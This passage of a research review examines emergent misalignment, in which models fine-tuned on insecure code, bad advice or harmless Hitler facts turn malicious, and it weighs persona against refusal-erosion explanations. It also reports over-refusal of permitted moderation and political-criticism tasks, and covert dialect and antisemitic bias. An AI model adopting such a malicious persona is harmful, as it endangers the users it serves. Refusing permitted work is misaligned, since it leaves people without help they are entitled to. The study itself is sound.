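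Marks and colleagues also cite work on an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same axis exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. However, they warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns created by post-training. If so, the published evidence makes the persona explanation look better than it is. They are unsure how complete the explanation is.

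### Becoming Hitler from harmless facts

These experiments trained models on bad advice. Betley and colleagues later trained a model on harmless biographical facts that fit Hitler, and it took on his persona. A filter for hateful training examples would miss these facts because none of them is hateful. The model could connect them to Hitler only because it had learned about him from human writing.

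Facts in the prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that chat models sometimes answered in a person's character when biographical facts about that person came before the question. To prevent this, the researchers made 200 training pairs with the Hitler persona, placing 4 to 32 facts before each question, and trained the model to answer as it would have without the facts. The model stopped adopting Hitler's persona, and also those of other people who were not in the training data. It seems to have learned a general habit of staying the assistant rather than a rule about Hitler.

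Not every version of the training generalised so well. One version stopped the model from answering as Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi, but the model still took on the personas of Attila, Rasputin and Genghis Khan. It had learned something closer to a rule against a kind of content. The model could therefore learn either this narrower rule or the broader one from the same 200 pairs, depending on how the researchers trained it.

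Ideology can spread from equally dull training material. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on defensible answers to economics questions that leaned either right or left. Its answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste shifted in the same direction. They report that 200 questions were enough. The study concerns ordinary politics, not racism, but its results are hard to explain unless the model had learned which opinions go together in people.

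### Or a thin layer of refusals

A rival explanation, which doesn't involve personas, is that pretraining leaves a model able to write almost anything and post-training only superficially trains it to refuse. On this account, further training overwrites the refusals, and the behavior they suppressed returns. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the insecure-code experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the experiment supported a common suspicion that all current alignment methods are "highly superficial". He was struck by how tiny the set of faulty code was compared with the pretraining text.

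Overwriting is certainly part of the explanation. Cao and colleagues found that even harmless training can weaken refusals, although harmfulness could still be detected inside their models. But overwriting alone doesn't explain several of the results.

Training on incorrect advice damaged the model, while training on the same amount of correct advice did almost no damage. The model that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing was also much less malicious than the one trained on insecure code. Both results are hard to explain if the damage comes only from overwriting what the network learned earlier.

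The most direct test used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, so it had no refusal training to overwrite. The company had filtered refusals out of its post-training examples and rewarded it for answering every query. Before it was trained on the bad advice, this version gave malicious answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After that training, Wang and colleagues found broad misbehaviour at about the same level as in the ordinary GPT-4o. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became more malicious than the ordinary one. Refusal training may therefore give some protection, but losing it does not explain why a model becomes malicious.

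Wang and colleagues repaired the GPT-4o that had learned from insecure code by training it on just 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. Secure code contains no refusals, so it is unlikely to have taught the model to refuse again, but it is good evidence that whoever wrote it is conscientious.

After OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in its hidden reasoning, which fits the persona explanation. A model can produce such phrases without them affecting its behavior, but the evidence from the steering experiments doesn't depend on them.

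The model's refusal to give a napalm recipe doesn't fit either explanation well. It shows that the refusals had not simply worn away, but a convincing villain would have given the recipe. Refusals of blatant requests may be partly independent of the persona, because post-training contains so many examples of them. This was also a single request to a model that behaved well most of the time, so the refusal is limited evidence against either explanation.

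These are probably two different failures. When a chatbot complies with a request for a racist speech after training on maths problems, a weakened habit of refusing is a good explanation. When it calls Hitler a genius in reply to an innocent question, its persona has changed in some way. Both failures can occur together, as in the models that Vetter and colleagues examined, where the features for refusal and for villainy moved in opposite directions.

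### Disputes in 2026

Nadaf tested whether the persona structure exists before the harmful training. He had one chat model, Qwen2.5 14B, process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. From the difference in the model's activity, he extracted a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout the harmful training cut malicious answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the model without the harmful training produced malicious answers up to 45.4% of the time.

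This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from a single model, and the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf extracted the directions from a finished chat model, so he can't tell whether they came from pretraining. He also failed to reproduce the contrast with the security course. His models gave malicious answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the plain insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the expected order. Intent had a visible effect in the first step of training but not in the answers. The failure to reproduce the contrast in a smaller model matters because the contrast is one of the best arguments for the persona explanation.

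Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation outright. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on each of 822 test questions was from its activity on the harmful training examples. The closer a question was to those examples, the more malicious the answer after training. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They then used four models and a wider set of questions to compare this result with two ways of making a model act evil without the harmful training.

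| How the model became malicious | Average correlation with distance | Average maliciousness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.75 | 27.7 |
| A system prompt telling it to be evil | −0.08 | 49.9 |
| Eight examples of evil answers in the prompt | +0.43 | 17.5 |

They argue that a model with an evil persona should be evil everywhere, as the prompted models roughly were, but the trained models were malicious mainly on questions like those in their training. Form also mattered, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of malicious answers by about half on average. When they took the "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's rate of malicious answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

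These findings rule out the idea that the model switches completely to one general villain. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the model has many possible personas, whose likelihood depends on the context. Training on bad medical advice might make a reckless adviser likely when someone wants advice, without affecting other situations. But this version is also harder to refute. Unless its defenders can say in advance which contexts will be affected, a prompt's similarity to the training data is a better predictor of the model's behaviour than the persona is.

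Costa and Vicente (2026) propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training damages the model's ability to tell personas apart. When their misaligned models answered questionnaires in character, they gave extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when the same question was repeated. Such damage would explain the incoherence Evans described, which a clean switch to another speaker would not.

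The latest work tries to predict how far a trained persona will spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that behaviour trained under a special role, such as "Competitor", spreads further if the role is close to the model's default persona. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary web text to bring the two closer together, then trained the model to cheat on tasks under that role. A measure of how confined the cheating was to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that an unsafe persona spreads more when training changes the network's earlier layers rather than its later ones, while a flattering persona spreads about equally either way. Neither paper tests racist or Nazi content, so nobody yet knows how to predict which harmless-looking dataset will make a chatbot praise Hitler.

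## Refusals that are missing or misplaced

Even when nobody has retrained them or tampered with their instructions, chatbots refuse some harmless requests and let some hateful ideas pass without objection. These errors should reflect the developer's rules if the rules account is right, and the habits of human writers if the text account is right. Most of the evidence comes from finished chatbots, so it shows the errors more clearly than their causes.

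### Refusing to clean up hate speech

A moderator might ask a chatbot to rewrite an abusive post politely, which OpenAI's rules allow. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine chat models this task in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, using about 47,000 abusive English posts from three datasets. The refusal rate ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B on the Davidson dataset to 32.5% for Mixtral on HateXplain. These figures include replies that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture, so outright refusals were rarer. An AI model labelled the replies, and it agreed with one of the human annotators on only 83.5% of a test sample. The lowest rates could therefore consist largely of labelling errors.

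Refusals were most common on HateXplain, which contains many more names of social groups than the other two datasets. Swearing seems to have mattered less, since only about 20% of the refused HateXplain posts contained a swear word. To find out which subjects set off refusals, the researchers calculated

bias ratio = category's share of refused posts / category's share of all posts

A ratio above 1 means that models refused posts in that category disproportionately often. The average was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. Race and ethnicity were between 1.16 and 1.30, and gender and sex were at 0.81. But the refused posts were more toxic than average, and the ratios don't correct for that. Posts about nationality may simply have been more toxic than posts about gender.

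A model can learn to treat a group's name as a sign that it should refuse. Suppose a developer trains it to answer 10,000 ordinary requests, 100 of which name a religion or nationality, and to refuse 200 hateful requests, 180 of which name one. The model is then trained to refuse 180 of the 280 requests that name a group (64%), but only 20 of the 9,920 that don't (0.2%). A group's name therefore strongly predicts refusal, and training will not correct the shortcut unless the developer includes enough harmless requests that mention a group.

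Pretraining could teach the same association. If people online often object when a hostile sentence names a religion, a base model will learn to predict an objection there, whatever the user asks it to do with the sentence. Developers can also add the association to the pretraining text, which may partly explain why SafeLM refused so many harmless requests.

An editor whose job is to clean up abusive posts would rarely refuse to do it, so a chatbot's refusal points towards post-training. The result for politics fits this explanation less well, because politics was more overrepresented than race, even though rules against hatred usually protect people by race, religion or nationality and seldom by political belief. Human writers treat politics as touchy, but developers may also train models to be careful about it. Im and colleagues did not test base models, which might have shown whether the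 association existed before post-training.

Refusal rates varied with language. GPT-4o mini refused 11.78% of the HateXplain posts in English, but 1.09% when another model first translated them into Chinese. The model was the same and the posts meant roughly the same thing, so its refusals depended heavily on the English wording. That would make sense if most of its safety examples were in English. The translation may also have softened the insults, and Im and colleagues suspect that models are worse at detecting abuse in Chinese. Refusals do not fall in every language other than English. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of a set of Spanish posts, though these were different posts from the English ones.

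### Persian and English

In July 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Lost in Translation*, a comparison of chatbot replies in English and Persian. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran, repeating each question ten times in each language. The ADL reports 800 replies, although this design would produce only 640.

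All four chatbots were less likely to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the word an antisemitic trope. In Persian, where the equivalent is a familiar derogatory adjective, it mostly discussed geopolitics. Grok said in English that there was no credible evidence that Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", but one of its Persian replies denied only that he was one "in the strictest sense". These Persian replies lacked an objection more than a refusal, because a good reply could answer either question while rejecting its premise.

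The ADL gives no rates for these failures. Its researchers read the Persian replies in a translation by Gemini, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 summarise the replies to guide their own reading. The translation could account for some of the hedging, but probably not for a difference as large as the one over "Jewlike".

There are at least three possible reasons for the weaker performance in Persian:

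- **Less text.** The model may have read too little Persian to recognise the trope reliably.
- **Different text.** It may have read plenty of Persian in which people use the word without comment.
- **Less post-training.** The developer may have supplied fewer Persian examples and comparisons, or the people rating Persian replies may have overlooked the slur.

The ADL thinks that Persian text is scarcer and less likely to challenge antisemitic tropes, and that Persian-speaking annotators may miss those tropes. Evidence from Chinese also suggests that the content of the text matters. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* of chatbots trained on text that governments had influenced. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it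 said that the answer depends on the definition.

Some of the Persian failures may come from differences in web search rather than from training. The war had begun on 28 February 2026, only days before the tests, so the chatbots probably learned of it by searching the web. ChatGPT's English replies contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian replies contained none. If it searched less often in Persian, its answers would be out of date and draw on fewer sources that identify the slur. The ADL says it isn't clear why the Persian replies so often ignored current events.

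With web search turned off, researchers could start by comparing a base model with its chat version in both languages. The equation for prior and reward implies that

language gap after post-training = language gap in the base model + difference between the two pushes

where each gap is the English log-odds of naming the antisemitism minus the Persian log-odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model names it 30% of the time in English and 10% in Persian, and the chat model 90% and 40%. The gap grows from 1.35 to 2.60, so a little over half of it was there before post-training.

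The rest could come from having fewer Persian examples, or from a base model that understands Persian too poorly to learn from them. Training the same base model on matching examples in both languages would help distinguish these causes. Researchers would have to pretrain several models to separate the effect of the amount of Persian text from the effect of its content. They could add passages that name and reject antisemitism while holding the amount of Persian constant, then vary the amount while keeping the mixture the same. The ADL saw only the replies of finished products, so it could not make any of these comparisons.

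### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open model and run it without the company's filters. The ADL's *The Safety Divide* tested 17 open models on ten prompts, running each prompt ten times per model. Some prompts asked for antisemitic material, including arguments that the Holocaust didn't happen, and others asked for dangerous information, such as how to make explosives. The models produced harmful content in 14% of replies to the request for Holocaust denial, and none refused a prompt based on a well-known antisemitic conspiracy theory.

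The researchers combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a score out of 100. The best open model in the main results, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 84, and the worst, Google's Gemma 3, scored 57. They also tested two closed models for comparison: GPT-4o scored 94, but the newer GPT-5 scored 75.

These scores are a poor measure of antisemitism. The researchers searched the replies for keywords and counted "racist" and "discriminate" as harmful, so a reply that explains why a stereotype is racist could count against a model. The ADL acknowledges that its method can lose context, although people also reviewed replies. It suggests that GPT-5 may have scored lower because OpenAI designed it to give safe partial answers where GPT-4o would refuse. By contrast, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 99 by refusing nearly everything, and the ADL left it out of most of its results.

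That model also shows that an open model can be extremely cautious. The closed model Grok, meanwhile, came last in a separate ADL test of six models, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). JNS, a Jewish news agency, reports that the other five included Meta's Llama and DeepSeek, whose developers release open models. Many open models are also much smaller than GPT-4o. One of the 17 had only 1.5 billion parameters and gave partly nonsensical answers. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of size, training text and post-training, so we can't tell from it whether any of them caused a particular failure.

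### Prejudice without hateful words

Post-training could stop a model from insulting a group while leaving it prejudiced against the group's members. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with African American English. The researchers gave 12 models short texts in the dialect, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and texts in standard American English, some of which were exact equivalents of the dialect texts. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they then measured which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts each model associated with the writer.

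GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked African American English most strongly to adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder case they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant used the dialect. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the models' strongest associations were all positive, even though those with the dialect were all negative.

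Of the models tested, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human preferences. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training conceals racism without removing it, and so widens the gap between open and covert stereotypes. The evidence that covert prejudice survives is strong, but it is less clear that preference training produced all of the positive statements. RoBERTa and T5 had no such training, yet when the prompt named African Americans, these models also described them more favourably than people did in any of the surveys used for comparison. Some of that politeness must have come from human writing, perhaps because writers who mention race explicitly are often careful about it.

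The covert prejudice may survive because post-training changes the relative likelihood of two replies only if their rewards differ. Raters will mark down a racist insult, but they have no reason to object when a model suggests "cook" for one writer unless they also see it suggest "professor" for another. Without that comparison, the reward does nothing to correct the bias the model learned from its training text.

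Post-training can also introduce bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream white English. The models often gave texts in the dialect lower scores, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect. They may have inherited part of this bias from pretraining.

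More recent work has found similar problems in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in two dialects. The bias was stronger when a model judged both dialects together.

Jewish names can have a comparable effect. In *From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, 2026), researchers had ChatGPT produce 126 typically Jewish and 126 non-Jewish names and write a 100-word biography for each. They then deleted the names and all references to religion and had a different AI model rate the characters, as Jeffay (2026) recounts in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. That model rated the characters who had started with Jewish names as more competent, privileged and dominant, but less likable. When the researchers asked which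 fictional characters had similar traits, the answers included Sherlock Holmes and Michael Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*.

Hundreds of Americans who read the biographies without the names saw the same pattern, according to Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026). So the biographies themselves differed, not just the second model's ratings of them. Gutman and Gilead attribute the difference to stereotypes in the training text. They are likely right, since a developer would hardly train a model to make Jewish characters less likable, but they tested only finished chatbots, so they could not confirm this. A rule against antisemitic statements would not have prevented the result, because no single biography needs to contain one.

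### Refusals that depend on the user

A chatbot may also refuse a request from one person and grant it to another. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short message in which an invented user introduced themselves. The requests concerned political arguments and censored or illegal information, and the researchers did not test hateful content separately.

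The model refused 44% of conservative users' requests for conservative arguments and 68% of their requests for liberal ones. For liberal users, it refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments and 40% of requests for liberal ones. It also refused requests for censored information more often from women than from men, and more often from Asian Americans than from other ethnic groups. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, 5 to 10 percentage points more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, depending on the kind of request. Across the league, the more conservative a team's real supporters were, the more the model treated invented fans of that team like conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

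Developers probably never wrote a rule about Chargers fans, so the model must have learned the connection between teams and politics from human writing. Post-training could have taught it to act on that connection, because raters who prefer replies they agree with will reward a model for guessing their opinions. These refusals probably depended on both the training text and post-training.

The study is better evidence that the differences exist than of how large they are. GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, wrote the introductions itself, and there were only five for each identity. The Asian American introductions always named the country the family had come from, while the Black and white ones sometimes did not. Li, Chen and Saphra also kept only the requests that, in a trial, the model had refused to some users and granted to others, which makes the differences larger than they would be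 for ordinary requests.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they write in a dialect. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for one-sentence responses. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English instead, refusals almost disappeared, but the replies were more negative.

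That fits the idea that a group's name can trigger a refusal by itself. But the researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from an AI model and made them chattier than the standard English one. For example, the African American English version began with "Yo". The study had no version in casual standard English, so it is hard to know whether the models were responding to the dialect or to the informal tone.

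### Refusing to criticise rulers

A refusal to criticise a living dictator is harder to explain than a refusal to praise Hitler. OpenAI's rules allow critical discussion of politics, and plenty of writing in English attacks the governments of China and Saudi Arabia.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies on such requests in March 2026, asking for protest flyers, satirical limericks, opinions and justifications of violence. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the ten models was Meta's. Half of the requests concerned places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other half places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The table shows how often the models refused.

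| Request | Places without enforced laws | Places with enforced laws |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justification of violence, or violent satire | 94% | 92% |

The difference appeared only in requests for critical flyers and limericks. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the hosting companies' optional filters, so neither the user's location nor those filters can explain it. They counted a bland or flattering limerick as a refusal.

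The laws themselves are one possible cause. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, and cited the Thai law against insulting him. But the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it refused. Taiwan also doesn't fit this explanation. It has no enforced law of this kind, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four places without such laws. The model may have treated Taiwan as sensitive because so much writing about the island concerns its dispute with China, or because the model's developer had trained it to be careful about disputed territory.

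Company policy is another possible cause, but the models did not follow the policies they described. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it did not make flyers against any political leader, but it made them every time when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. Refusal rates also differed greatly between models. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for flyers or limericks, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% in places without enforced laws and 59% in places with them. Differences this large would point to post-training if all the developers used much the same web text, but they do not publish their full training data. The Board's figures for several other models are also inconsistent.

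The training text could also have produced the pattern without any rule. News reports about Thailand often describe people going to prison for insulting the king, so a model might learn that helping with such a flyer is dangerous. Some replies to the opinion questions fit this explanation. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the other places. The Board suggests that weak associations from the text explain some of the differences and post-training explains the more consistent ones, but says it cannot determine the cause.

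*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), however, reports that the country involved made no difference to refusals in its set of politically sensitive prompts. Its prompts differed from the Board's, and the Board's results show that the kind of request matters.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, controlled the wording more tightly by giving ten models identical political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Models from Chinese developers refused much more often when the setting was China. These models also refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests for criticism, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government.

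That resembles Chinese censorship, which earlier research found to be harsher on calls for collective action than on complaints. Chinese regulations require AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability, so a rule is an obvious explanation. But censorship also changes the text models learn from. If censors delete most posts that help organise a rally, a model trained on what remains will have seen few people agreeing to help. Liu, Yu and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of training data and other developer choices.

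A better test would follow one model through its training. *AuAu* (2026), which tests how often models give authoritarian answers, did this with four versions of the open model Olmo 3, from the base model to the finished one. In realistic tasks, the base model already gave few authoritarian answers, and training it to follow instructions reduced the number further. The same comparison with the Board's flyers would show at which stage of training the refusals appear. Researchers could also set the request in a fictional kingdom and change only whether its law forbids insulting the king. If the model refused more often when the law forbade it, the model would be reacting to the legal risk in the prompt rather than to what it had learned about a particular country.
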